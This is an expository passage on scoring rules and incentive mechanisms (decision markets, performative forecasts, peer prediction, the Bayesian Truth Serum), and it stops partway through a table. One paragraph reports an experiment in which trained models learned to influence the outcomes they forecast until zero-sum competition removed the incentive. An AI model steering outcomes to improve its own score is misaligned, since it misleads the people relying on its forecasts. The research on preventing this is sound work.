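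This score works like a sale of shares that each pay a dollar if the project succeeds. An adviser who reports 0.6 gets 1.2 shares for 36 cents. The price of each further share rises as she buys, and she stops when it reaches what she thinks a share is worth, so the number she buys reveals her belief. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that every proper score for a payer who follows the adviser's recommendation has this form. The payer gives or sells the adviser shares in his project, on terms that don't depend on the option she recommends.

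With more than two outcomes, this limits what he can learn. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that he can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and its expected value to him, not about its variance or the chance of a disaster. If two options were equally valuable to him but she expected more pay from the more predictable one, she would still recommend that one when the other was slightly better. The difference in pay can be large. If the best option has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad option has one certain outcome, the quadratic score pays an honest adviser 0.1 on average for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one.

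Chen and colleagues also study a payer who asks only for a recommendation. They find that the payer can get the adviser to name the payer's preferred option without having to choose at random. This holds for a broad class of payer preferences, including wanting the highest expected value.

Shares also make the adviser's pay depend on luck even when her advice is good, and if several advisers hold shares, one who knows nothing useful profits from the others' knowledge. The payer may be able to divide the work instead. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, an expert who knows the best option recommends it and receives a share of the result, while another forecasts what will happen and receives the quadratic score. The forecaster can be honest because the payer follows the recommendation regardless of her forecast.

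### Several advisers

Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Traders take turns forecasting the result of each option. The payer then uses the final forecasts to choose an option and cancels all bets on the others. Each trader earns the score of her forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced.

Chen and colleagues show how this fails using the example of a company choosing whether to invest in solar or wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company invests in solar, which she considers the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

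Othman and Sandholm found that every score suited to the highest-chance rule allows similar manipulation in a market. Random choice doesn't always prevent it. In an example from Chen and Kash that uses the proportional rule, the market correctly gives two options chances of 0.8 and 0.7. The next trader does best to change both to 0.75, because this lowers the average score of the previous forecast, which she has to pay. Dividing both scores by the probability of the final choice solves the problem, since her report no longer affects what she expects to pay for the old forecast. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) extends decision markets to traded contracts.

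*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has advisers compete directly, with each one's gain equal to the others' loss. For example, two advisers both believe that A has a chance of 0.6 and B a chance of 0.1, and each receives her own score for the funded project minus her rival's. If the rival is honest, no forecast has a higher expected score than the rival's on either project. An adviser therefore gains nothing by steering the payer to B, because both advisers would receive the extra 0.30 that B offers and it would cancel. The payer can always take the best option, and he pays nothing in total for the scores.

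*Joint Scoring Rules* proves that only zero-sum competition makes this possible. In a small experiment, models trained against each other in this way stopped influencing outcomes sooner and more completely than models that were simply no longer rewarded for it.

The cancellation depends on what the rivals know. If the first adviser knows that B's chance is 0.1 while her rival honestly believes it is 0.4, she expects to win 0.18 if the payer funds B and nothing if he funds A, so she has a reason to steer him to B. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when each adviser might know something that could overturn the others' views, no adviser may profit when the payer's project goes badly. Competition therefore suits advisers with the same information, such as copies of one model, better than specialists.

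### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome without anyone choosing between options. A published warning that a bank may fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money. Researchers call forecasts that influence the outcome performative. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the payer could influence the event.

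Suppose the bank's risk of failure is 20% if the published forecast is zero, and rises by half a percentage point for each point of the forecast. Publishing a forecast of 40% then makes the risk 40%, so the forecast is correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a forecast a fixed point in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Under the quadratic score, it earns 0.52 on average. A forecast of zero makes the risk 20% and earns 0.60. The zero forecast is less accurate, but it scores higher because the lower risk makes the outcome easier to predict.

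Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best report is generally dishonest under any proper score. But if an event has only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, some scores bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the payer likes. For example, with the exponential curve *G*(*q*) = *e*^(10*q*), the forecaster of the bank's failure reports 50% and the risk becomes 45%. With *e*^(50*q*), she reports 42% and the risk becomes 41%. The steeper the curve, the more she loses from an error relative to what she gains by moving the risk. But the second curve is *e*⁵⁰ times as steep at one end as at the other, so any realistic budget leaves almost no incentive for accuracy at low forecasts.

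With more than two outcomes, no score can do this. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also consider performative stability, which requires a report to be optimal only for a forecaster who takes the resulting probabilities as given. Proper scores lead such a forecaster to a fixed point, but the payer then relies on her not noticing her own influence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes and constructs a simple class of scores that discourage manipulation where strictly proper ones fail. If nobody needs to act on a forecast, the payer can avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret until the outcome is known.

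### Reviewers whose scores decide acceptance

A journal that relies on a reviewer's report to decide whether to publish a paper faces the adviser problem, and it never learns whether the result of a rejected paper would have held up. Suppose the journal wants to publish a paper if the chance that its result will hold up is at least 0.5, and pays the reviewer the quadratic score only for papers it publishes. By reporting 0.5, she earns 50 cents whether or not the result holds up, so she has a reason to get a paper published even if she thinks its result has no chance of holding up.

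The journal can fix this by paying 25 cents for a rejection and Othman and Sandholm's score for an acceptance. A reviewer who believes the probability is 0.8 expects 64 cents if she reports it. One who believes it is 0.4 expects 15 cents if she reports 0.5 to get the paper accepted, so she prefers the 25 cents for a rejection. The journal learns the reviewer's probability for the papers it accepts, but for those it rejects, it learns only that the probability is below 0.5.

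This assumes that the reviewer doesn't care about the decision. If she believes 0.4 and wants the paper accepted, a private benefit of more than 10 cents is enough to make her report 0.5. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, compensates the expert for decisions she dislikes, which requires the payer to know how much those decisions matter to her. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) considers a payer who designs both the score and the approval rule, and finds that his best approval rule destroys properness. A journal therefore can't choose its acceptance threshold first and assume that any proper score will keep the reports honest.

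The journal can also learn the probabilities for rejected papers without publishing any of them. It can pay for replications of one rejected paper in 20, chosen at random, and multiply the reviewer's score for those papers by 20. The formula uses the chance that the journal sees the result, and a replication shows whether a finding holds up even if the paper is never published. Replication wouldn't be enough to score forecasts of how often other researchers will cite a paper, because publication affects citations. For those forecasts, the journal would have to accept some papers at random.

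## Two raters and many similar items with no answer key

A journal that pays for replications can score reports against the results. Someone who needs judgments on several thousand photographs, restaurants or essays usually has no such results to pay for, and can only compare what different raters report about the same items.

Paying raters for matching verdicts fails because they can match perfectly by calling everything good. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that other payment rules have a similar problem when two raters judge a single item with two possible signals. Every rule that asks only for verdicts and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium that pays more than honesty and reveals nothing. With many items, the payer can see how often each rater gives each verdict and work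 out how much agreement to expect by chance.

### Paying for shared information

Under Kong and Schoenebeck's Mutual Information Paradigm, the payer picks a peer for each rater at random and pays the rater MI(her reports; the peer's reports), where MI is an information-monotone measure of mutual information. Such a measure is symmetric and nonnegative, equals zero when the two variables are independent, and obeys the data processing inequality.

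Their Theorem 3.3 states that honesty is then a dominant strategy. Let *S* be the rater's signal, *s*(*S*) what she reports, and *R* the peer's reports. Any strategy *s* that uses only her signal garbles it, so

MI(*s*(*S*); *R*) ≤ MI(*S*; *R*).

The right side is what she earns by being honest. The step holds however the peer arrives at *R*, so the peer may be honest, careless or lying. The raters may also disagree about how their signals are related, because the inequality holds under each rater's own beliefs.

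Since the measure is symmetric, the inequality also applies to the peer's reports. If an honest peer starts to garble her signals, the rater's payment falls or stays the same, as does the peer's own. Raters who each rely on their own signal therefore can't raise their payments by agreeing to lie.

The paradigm is not yet a mechanism, because the payer doesn't know the probabilities needed to compute the measure, and one item gives him only a single pair of reports from which to estimate them. With a very large number of similar items, he can count how often each pair of verdicts occurs and compute the information from those frequencies. He doesn't need to know the raters' beliefs, and he asks them only for their verdicts. Kong and Schoenebeck believe this was the first mechanism to make honesty dominant without any way to verify the answers.

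### Measures that garbling cannot raise

If two raters' reports were independent, the probability of each pair of verdicts would be the product of the two separate probabilities. The f-mutual information is the distance between the actual table and the table that independence would give. Let *U*(*x*, *y*) be the actual probability of a pair and *V*(*x*, *y*) the product. For any convex function *f* with *f*(1) = 0, the measure is

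MI*ᶠ* = Σ *U*(*x*, *y*) · *f*( *V*(*x*, *y*) / *U*(*x*, *y*) ).

Taking *f*(*t*) = −ln *t* gives Shannon's measure. Taking *f*(*t*) = |*t* − 1| gives the sum of the absolute differences between *U* and *V*, which Kong and Schoenebeck call the total variation distance. (Many authors halve this sum.)

In the two-rater table, *U* is 0.4 when the raters agree on "good", 0.4 when they agree on "bad" and 0.1 for each kind of disagreement, and *V* is 0.25 everywhere. The total-variation information is therefore 4 × 0.15 = 0.60. The Shannon information is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193 nats, the same quantity as the 0.28 bits given earlier. If the second rater is honest, the first can expect the following:

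| First rater's strategy | Total variation | Shannon (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.193 |
| Calls half of the bad items good | 0.30 | 0.063 |
| Always says "good" | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps the labels | 0.60 | 0.193 |

The proof of the data processing inequality uses the convexity of *f* once.

1. Suppose the rater reports *r* with probability *M*(*x*, *r*) after seeing *x*. The probability of the pair (*r*, *y*) becomes *U′*(*r*, *y*) = Σ *M*(*x*, *r*) *U*(*x*, *y*), summed over her signals. The product *V* changes in the same way, to *V′*(*r*, *y*) = Σ *M*(*x*, *r*) *V*(*x*, *y*).
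2. In each new cell, the ratio *V′*/*U′* is therefore a weighted average of the old ratios in the cells that she has merged into it.
3. Because *f* is convex, its value at this average is at most the average of its values at the old ratios.
4. Multiply by *U′* and add up all the cells. The probabilities of her reports after each signal sum to one, so the upper bound adds up to the original information.

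If a rater calls half of the bad items good, both reports are "good" with probability 0.45. Eight ninths of that probability comes from a cell with ratio 0.625 and one ninth from a cell with ratio 2.5, so the weighted average ratio is 0.833. The value of −ln is 0.182 at 0.833, while the weighted average of its values at the two old ratios is 0.316. She loses 0.45 times the difference.

The inequality also protects an honest rater from a biased peer. Suppose the second rater calls half of her bad items good. Under the matching rule, the first rater earns an average of 65 cents by being honest and 75 cents by always saying "good". Under the total-variation measure, the first rater earns 0.30 by being honest, 0.15 by also calling half of her bad items good, and nothing by always saying "good".

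### When a lie costs something

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that every strategy other than a permutation strictly lowers the payment if *f* is strictly convex, the peer is honest and the table is "fine-grained", meaning that the ratio *V*/*U* differs between every two cells. The two-rater table is not fine-grained, because the ratio is 0.625 in both cells where the raters agree. The loss is still strict, because a rater who garbles her own reports merges only cells with the same peer report, and the two cells with the peer report "good" have different ratios, 0.625 and 2.5.

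The printed condition is far stronger than the theorem needs. If the raters are interchangeable, "good, bad" always has the same ratio as "bad, good", so their table can never be fine-grained. The theorem holds if any two of the rater's signals lead her to different beliefs about the peer's signal, which Shnayder and colleagues call stochastic relevance. The ratio *V*/*U* equals the peer's overall probability of *y* divided by the probability of *y* given the rater's signal, so different beliefs produce different ratios in at least some of the merged cells. If two signals lead to the same belief, no payment based on the peer's report can give her a strict incentive to distinguish them.

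Total variation is weaker because |*t* − 1| is straight on either side of 1. Suppose two graders sort essays into bad, good and excellent, with these probabilities:

| | Second grader: bad | Second grader: good | Second grader: excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: bad | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| First grader: good | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| First grader: excellent | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The two raters always agree about which essays are bad, but they agree only 60% of the time about whether the others are good or excellent. If both call every excellent essay "good", the total-variation information stays at 1.00, so paying them by this measure gives them no reason to separate excellent essays from good ones. The Shannon information falls from 0.703 to 0.693, so paying by that measure makes honesty strictly better, though by less than 2%.

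### Information measured by a scoring rule

A rater's report is informative if it helps predict what her peer will report. The payer can measure the improvement with any proper score. If *G* is the score's convex function, *X* the rater's report and *Y* the peer's, the Bregman mutual information is

E[*G*(Pr[*Y* | *X*])] − *G*(Pr[*Y*]).

This is the reward for evidence from the forecaster's case, with the peer's report in place of the weather.

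With the quadratic score, *G* is the sum of the squared probabilities. In the original two-rater table, the peer's report is equally likely to be good or bad, so *G* is 0.50 before the rater reports. After an honest report, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and *G* is 0.68, a gain of 0.18. If the rater calls half of the bad items good, the probabilities after her "good" are only 0.6 and 0.4, and *G* is 0.52. Her "bad" still gives 0.68, but she says it for only a quarter of the items, so *G* averages 0.56 and the gain falls to 0.06.

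The prediction from a garbled report is an average of the predictions from the underlying signals. Since *G* is convex, averaging can't raise the expected value, so honesty remains a dominant strategy under any proper score.

Only the rater's own side has this protection, however. A peer who garbles her reports may make them easier to predict, and the rater's payment can then rise. With the three grades, the graders' payments under the three measures are as follows:

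| What the graders do | Total variation | Shannon | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 1.00 | 0.703 | 0.385 |
| She alone drops "excellent" (her payment) | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.375 |
| Both drop "excellent" | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.500 |

Under the quadratic measure, a grader who drops "excellent" alone loses 0.010. But if both graders drop it, each earns 30% more than if both were honest. Neither can gain by returning to honesty, because once her peer has dropped the grade, she earns 0.500 whether or not she uses it herself. Honesty is therefore dominant under this rule, but a less informative equilibrium pays more. Kong and Schoenebeck warn that Bregman mutual information can fail in this way.

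### Where the two families meet

With the logarithmic score, the improvement in predicting the peer's report is the average of ln(Pr[*y* | *x*] / Pr[*y*]). Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by Pr[*x*] turns this into Shannon's formula. Shannon information therefore belongs to both families. *On Experiments* (2025) derives the same identity for a general statistical experiment and obtains the data processing inequality from a broader theorem about losses. In *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2023), the expected reward for revealing information to a prediction market is likewise a conditional mutual information.

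Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) prove in *Information Measures* that, up to scale, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only one that is both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence, for any number of outcomes, including two. The exception for two outcomes is instead about whether other scores can also protect against garbling by the peer.

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) considers how much side information improves the prediction of a variable. It requires that recoding the variable without losing relevant information should not increase the improvement. If the variable has three or more possible values, only the logarithmic score meets this requirement.

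A variant of the three-grade example shows why the quadratic score fails. Suppose the graders divide the essays that aren't bad into "good" and "excellent" purely by chance. If the peer drops this distinction, the reports lose no information about the other grader's signal, and the Shannon information stays at 0.693. But the quadratic measure rises from 0.375 to 0.500. A payer using a scoring rule for three or more grades therefore needs the logarithmic score if honesty is to be dominant and also pay everyone the most.

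With two values, the only lossless recoding is to swap the labels, so every convex *G* that treats the two labels alike meets the requirement. But the requirement covers only lossless recoding, and a peer can also discard information. For two outcomes, the divergence of the quadratic score is 2(*p* − *q*)², and Jiao and colleagues show that it satisfies the full data processing inequality. For good-or-bad verdicts, the quadratic measure therefore has the same protection on both sides as Shannon's.

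Some symmetric *G* are less safe, such as the V-shaped curve with its tip at 0.5, which rewards a forecaster for naming the more likely outcome. Suppose a peer finds 80% of items good, and the rater's signal moves this probability to 90% or 70% with equal chance. The rater earns nothing for her signal because "good" is the more likely report either way. If the peer starts to report "bad" for three eighths of the items she finds good, the probabilities of a "good" report fall from 80%, 90% and 70% to 50%, 56.25% and 43.75%. The rater's signal now changes which report is more likely, so the peer's lie raises the rater's payment from zero to 0.0625.

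### Raters who must look at the items

So far, the raters have received their signals without effort. Kong and Schoenebeck also study raters who either put effort into examining an item or see nothing related to anyone else's signal.

A rater might save effort by examining only half of the items and calling the rest good. Her reports then have the same pattern as those of the rater who examines everything and calls half of the bad items good. Her Shannon information falls from 0.193 to 0.063, so she does half of the work for only a third of the payment. If the payer offers a dollar per nat and each examination costs her 5 cents, she nets 14.3 cents per item by examining everything, 3.8 cents by examining half and nothing by examining none.

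The general result, their Theorem 4.4, requires the measure to be convex. Suppose a rater reports one way on some share of the items and another way on the rest, without revealing which is which. Convexity means the information in her reports is at most the weighted average of what each way would give on its own. Items she doesn't examine contribute nothing, so her payment is at most proportional to the share she examines, while her cost is exactly proportional to it. She therefore does best to examine every item or none, and if she examines them all, she can't do better than to report honestly.

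Every f-mutual information is convex in this sense. Kong and Schoenebeck don't extend the result to Bregman mutual information because, they say, it may not be convex. But it is always convex on the rater's own side. Each of her reports leads to a prediction that averages what the report would mean if she had examined the item and what it would mean if she hadn't, and *G* at an average is at most the average of *G*. So her best choice is still all or nothing. Their other guarantee, that a rater earns more when more of her peers do the work, may fail because it depends on the peer's side of the inequality.

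Whether she works depends on how many others do, because the reports of a peer who hasn't looked at the items carry no information about hers. In the example with Shannon information, her expected payment per item is 19.3 cents times the share of peers who examine the items and report honestly. This covers her cost of 5 cents only if the share is above 26%. If everyone expects everyone else to be idle, nobody works. Idle raters who all say "good" earn the highest possible payment under the matching rule but nothing here, so here they have a common interest in moving to the equilibrium where everyone works.

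The all-or-nothing model leaves out the rater who skims. Suppose the payer offers a dollar per unit of total-variation information. A careful reading costs the rater 20 cents. Skimming costs 5 cents and gives the same verdict as a careful reading 90% of the time. If the other rater is honest and careful, a careful rater earns 60 cents and nets 40, while a skimmer earns 48 cents and nets 43. To make careful reading the better choice, the payer must offer more than $1.25 per unit, so that the extra 0.12 units are worth more than the extra 15 cents they cost.

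### Agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh had already found a simpler payment in 2013 for items with two possible answers. A rater earns a dollar if her verdict on a shared item matches her peer's. She loses a dollar if her verdict on a second item matches the peer's verdict on a third. The raters don't know which item will be used for which comparison.

In the two-rater table, honest raters match with probability 0.8 on the shared item and 0.5 on unrelated items, so each expects to earn 30 cents. Raters who call everything good match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

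The 30 cents are half of the total-variation information of 0.60. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the payment is half of this information whenever two honest raters' answers are positively correlated. Positive correlation gives the cells where the raters agree more probability than independence would, and gives the other cells less by the same total. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment adds up only the excess, while total variation counts both the excess and the shortfall.

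If one or both of the raters lie, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment is at most half of the total-variation measure, and it can be much less. A rater who swaps the labels while her peer is honest matches on only 20% of the shared items, so she loses 30 cents on average. The total-variation measure would still be 0.60 because it doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship. Similarly, an honest rater loses 30 cents on average against a peer who swaps, and would earn 30 cents on average if she swapped too. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and no combination of strategies pays more, but it is not a dominant strategy. The advantage of their rule is that it works with just a few items.

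With more than two answers, the same rule can reward raters for merging grades. Shnayder and colleagues show that honest reporting still pays the most if the signals are "categorical", which means that each signal lowers the probability that the peer has seen any other signal. They found that peer grades on a large online course platform fail this condition. The three grades above also fail it, because seeing "good" raises the probability that the peer sees "excellent" from 25% to 40%. Honest graders agree on 80% of the essays and would agree on 37.5% by chance, so they earn 42.5 cents. If both report "good" when they see "excellent", they always agree and would agree on half by chance, so they earn 50 cents.

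This example also contradicts a remark in an appendix by Kong and Schoenebeck. They state that their analysis extends to more than two answers if each rater receives the correct answer at least half of the time. Two graders produce the probabilities in the three-grade table if they always recognise a bad essay and independently tell good from excellent correctly 72% of the time. These graders meet the condition, yet the rule pays more for merging the grades.

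As a remedy, Shnayder and colleagues propose the Correlated Agreement mechanism, which treats two verdicts as matching if they occur together more often than they would by chance. "Good" from one grader and "excellent" from the other therefore count as agreement, and the graders earn 50 cents whether or not they drop "excellent". The mechanism has a property that Shnayder and colleagues call informed truthfulness: no behaviour pays more than honesty, and reporting without looking pays strictly less.

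The same kind of subtraction works when the reports are probabilities, which rarely repeat exactly and so can't be tabulated by frequency. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Water from Two Rocks*, measure how well two forecasters agree about the same event, then subtract a convex function of how well their forecasts for different events agree. Forecasters who give the same number for every event gain nothing. The method assumes that the forecasters' information is independent once the outcome is known. Kong and Schoenebeck also use it to train two predictors on unlabeled data, where rewarding agreement alone would produce two constant predictors.

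### Why swapped labels earn as much

None of these payments gives raters more for honesty than for all swapping "good" and "bad", and no rule can always do so without knowledge of the raters' prior beliefs. Kong and Schoenebeck's proof uses populations that mirror each other, such as these two:

| | Both see "good" | They disagree | Both see "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
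| Population B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The payer receives the same reports from swapping in A as from honesty in B, so both pay the same. Likewise, swapping in B pays the same as honesty in A. If honesty paid strictly more than swapping in both populations, honesty in A would pay both more and less than honesty in B, which is impossible.

With more than two labels, repeating any relabelling enough times restores the original labels, so the same contradiction appears after more steps. The argument also shows that if honesty is a strict equilibrium in every population, so is swapping labels. When the payer can't assume the raters are interchangeable, the result also holds for raters who each relabel in their own way.

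Kong and Schoenebeck regard this as a mild limitation because swapping is unnatural, risky and no less work than honesty. The payer can also detect a swap with a little outside knowledge. If he knows that most items are good, as in population A, he can infer a swap when most reports are "bad". He can also check the reports on a few items whose answers he already knows. A lone rater who swaps is easier to spot because her verdicts tend to contradict everyone else's. She still earns the full amount under an f-mutual information payment, so the payer has to reverse her labels before he uses them.

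### Many items, similar items and shared cues

Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee assumes infinitely many items, and it fails with very few. Suppose two raters judge only two items from the original table, and the payer computes total-variation information from the observed frequencies. He pays 1.00 if each rater calls one item good and the other bad, and nothing otherwise. If her peer is honest, a rater expects 0.34 from reporting honestly. She expects 0.50 from calling the first item good and the second bad without looking, because her peer gives one verdict of each kind half of the time. With many items, the frequencies approach the true probabilities and this trick stops working.

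The items must also look alike to the raters before they examine them. Suppose the payer pools essays from two schools, and each grader finds 90% of the first school's essays good and 10% of the second's. Within each school, two honest graders agree on 88% of the essays, compared with 82% by chance. On the pooled essays, an honest grader with an honest peer earns 0.76 in total-variation information. A grader who calls all of the first school's essays good and all of the second's bad earns 0.80 without reading any.

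The payer can fix this by computing the information separately for each school and averaging the results. The grader who goes by the school then earns nothing and the honest grader earns 0.12. This restores the incentive, but the payer must now pay much more per unit of information to make up for the effort of reading an essay. The payer also has to know which visible differences matter.

Another assumption is that each rater uses one strategy for all items. If two raters saw the same numbered list, they could agree to call the odd-numbered items good and the others bad, and earn 1.00 without looking at any of them. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore assume that each rater sees the items in her own random order. A rater may still be honest about some items and careless about others, but because the items look alike and come in random order, this has the same effect as using one randomised strategy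 throughout. File names or other visible labels would let the raters coordinate again.

A random order doesn't help if graders can use an easier cue in the items themselves. Suppose half of the essays are long, and both graders call the long ones good and the short ones bad. They agree on every essay and each earns 1.00, compared with 0.60 for honest judgements of quality. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because their reports aren't garblings of the signals the payer wanted. Their verdicts also vary from essay to essay, so subtracting chance agreement doesn't remove the reward, as it would if they called everything good. Shnayder and colleagues attribute the objection to Gao and colleagues, who suggest checking a random share of the reports against the truth. That requires the payer to find the correct answer for at least a few items.

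## One question with no answer key

Sometimes the payer has only one question to ask and can't find the correct answer, as in a survey on whether people have ever texted while driving. Without a set of similar questions, he can't learn from the responses how often two people agree by chance. He still needs to know how one person's answer is related to another's. He can work this out from what he already knows about the population or ask people to predict each other's answers.

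### A payer who already knows the probabilities

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser take the first approach in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004). In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the quality is high and 0.45 if it is low. She then thinks another buyer's experience was good with probability 0.71 if her own was good and 0.54 if it was bad. If the payer simply rewarded matching reports, a buyer with a bad experience would therefore report a good one.

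Under their peer-prediction method, the buyer reports only whether her experience was good or bad, and the payer makes the forecast for her. He works out what an honest buyer with the experience she reported would believe about another buyer's report, and pays her a proper score for that forecast once the other report arrives. If her experience was bad and she says so, he enters a forecast of 0.54, and she expects a quadratic score of 0.50. If she calls it good instead, he enters 0.71 and she expects 0.44.

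The proof that honesty is an equilibrium takes three steps.

1. Suppose the peer is honest. Let *g*(· | *s*) be the probabilities that a rater who has seen *s* gives to the peer's possible signals. Since the peer is honest, these are also her probabilities for the peer's report.
2. If she reports *r*, the payer enters the forecast *g*(· | *r*).
3. A strictly proper score has its highest expectation at the forecast she believes, *g*(· | *s*), and she gets that forecast by reporting *s*.

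No other report does as well, as long as different signals lead to different forecasts. Miller and colleagues show that two signals lead to the same forecast only by coincidence. The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust that the payer's calculations are correct.

In the two-rater table used earlier, a report of "good" becomes a forecast of 80% "good". The quadratic score then pays 0.92 if the reports match and −0.28 if they differ. A rater with an honest peer expects 0.8 × 0.92 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.68 if she is honest and −0.04 if she lies. But if both raters call everything good, each gets 0.92, which is more than they expect from honesty. This is also an equilibrium, because a rater who changed her report alone would get −0.28.

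In a table this symmetrical, the method is the matching rule multiplied by 1.2, minus 0.28, so it has the same weakness. The problem is more general. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, note that raters can usually earn much more than they would by being honest if they all send whichever report pays best. They cite an online experiment by Gao and colleagues in which participants did this.

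Miller and colleagues also work out how to pay for effort and where the money could come from. In the two-rater table, someone who says "good" without looking at the item expects a score of 0.32, and looking raises that by 0.36. If looking costs her 72 cents, the payer must offer more than $2 per point. With three raters, he can also balance his budget. He scores the first against the second, the second against the third and the third against the first, then charges each rater the score of the rater he scored her against. She can't influence that score, so her incentives stay the same. But if the raters are equally well informed, the charge reduces each one's expected gain to zero. Miller and colleagues suggest taking deposits so that nobody leaves after a bad result.

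Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings. This works less well if the raters know something that the payer doesn't. A member of a grant panel might recognise the other reviewers' names and realise that most of them are economists. The payer's forecast would then differ from her own, and she might change her rating to bring the payer's forecast closer to hers. Miller and colleagues would let her report such information too, preferably before she reads the proposal.

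### How wrong the payer can be

The payer's probabilities don't have to be exactly right. *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* (Frongillo and Witkowski, 2017) considers all payment rules that depend only on a rater's verdict and her peer's. Under any such rule, the beliefs that lead her to each verdict form a cell of a power diagram, as they do when the payer scores a grade against a known outcome. Conversely, any power diagram with one cell per verdict gives a payment rule. The rule makes honesty strictly optimal exactly when each signal leaves the rater with a belief inside the cell for the matching verdict.

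With two verdicts, the diagram is a single cut-off. In the buyers' example, the quadratic score puts the cut-off halfway between the two forecasts, at about 0.62. The payer could get the same cut-off without mentioning forecasts by paying a dollar when both buyers say "bad", 60 cents when both say "good" and nothing when they differ.

Suppose he assumes that high and low quality are equally likely, but the buyers think that high quality has probability 0.7. After a bad experience, a buyer then believes with probability 0.61 that her peer had a good one. This is still below the cut-off, so she reports honestly. If the buyers start at 0.8, that probability is 0.66, and she reports her bad experience as good. In this example, honesty remains optimal for any starting belief between about 0.29 and 0.74, even if buyers' beliefs differ within that range.

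The matching rule can fail in more ways when there are more possible verdicts. Frongillo and Witkowski give the example of a rater who has seen the third of three signals and thinks her peer saw the first with probability 0.20, the second with 0.55 and the third with 0.25. Under the matching rule, she reports the second. The payer may be able to redraw the cells so that this belief falls in the third signal's cell, but then anyone who holds the same belief after seeing the second signal will lie.

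No payment based on verdicts alone can work for every population. A rater may think her peer will say "good" with probability 0.6 because she had a good experience with a mediocre product or a bad experience with a popular one. Her expected payment for each verdict depends only on that 0.6, so the same verdict pays best in both cases. The payer needs to know enough about the population to tell which experience leads to that belief.

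The choice of cells also limits how well he can reward effort. Frongillo and Witkowski prove that if the cells cover all possible beliefs and meet at a single point where every verdict has positive probability, he can change the payments only by multiplying them all by the same number and adding amounts that depend only on the peer's report. Suppose payments must lie between zero and a dollar. In the two-rater table, the best payment with a cut-off of one half is the matching rule itself, and looking at the item raises a rater's expected payment by 30 cents. For the buyers, the best payment with a cut-off of 0.62 is the one above, and examining the product raises a buyer's expected payment by only about 5 cents.

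When the cells meet like this, an algorithm by Frongillo and Witkowski computes the payments from them. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) gives a linear program that tests whether a proposed division of beliefs is a power diagram. Neither tool removes the uninformative equilibria. If both buyers always say "bad", each gets a dollar, more than the 44 cents they would average by reporting honestly.

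### Subtracting the forecast made without a report

Kong and Schoenebeck connect the method to mutual information by subtracting the score the payer's forecast would have received without the rater's report. In the two-rater table, that score is always 0.50. An honest rater is left with 0.18 on average, which is the Bregman mutual information found earlier. The subtraction doesn't affect incentives, because a rater can't change the amount subtracted.

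But if everyone says "good", each rater still gets 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42. The reports carry no information, but the payer still uses forecasts that assume honest raters. He credits each rater with raising the probability that the peer says "good" from 50% to 80%, when the peer was certain to say "good" from the start. The logarithmic score has the same flaw, since it pays 0.47 when everyone says "good" and 0.19 when everyone is honest.

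If he knew everyone would say "good", he would forecast 100% both with and without the report, and the payment would be zero. So he needs forecasts of what people will actually report.

Kong and Schoenebeck mention a modified version for two signals that makes honesty pay more than the other equilibria, but it still relies on knowing the prior. (It can't do this in the two-rater table, where swapping the labels leaves every probability unchanged.)

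### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gets the missing forecasts from the respondents themselves. His method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In the version that Kong and Schoenebeck analyse, it works as follows:

1. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer.
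2. The payer picks another respondent at random as her peer.
3. Her information score is the logarithm of the share of people who gave her answer, divided by the share that her peer predicted for it.
4. Her prediction score is the logarithm of the share that she predicted for her peer's answer, divided by the share who actually gave it.
5. The payer multiplies the information score by a number α greater than one and adds the prediction score.

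Suppose that either 40% or 10% of drivers have texted at the wheel, and that before considering their own behaviour everyone thinks these two figures equally likely. A driver who has texted raises the probability of the higher figure to 0.8, so she predicts that 34% will answer "yes". A driver who hasn't texted lowers it to 0.4 and predicts 22%. If everyone else is honest, the average information scores are these:

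| True share who have texted | Answering "yes" | Answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.42 | −0.20 |
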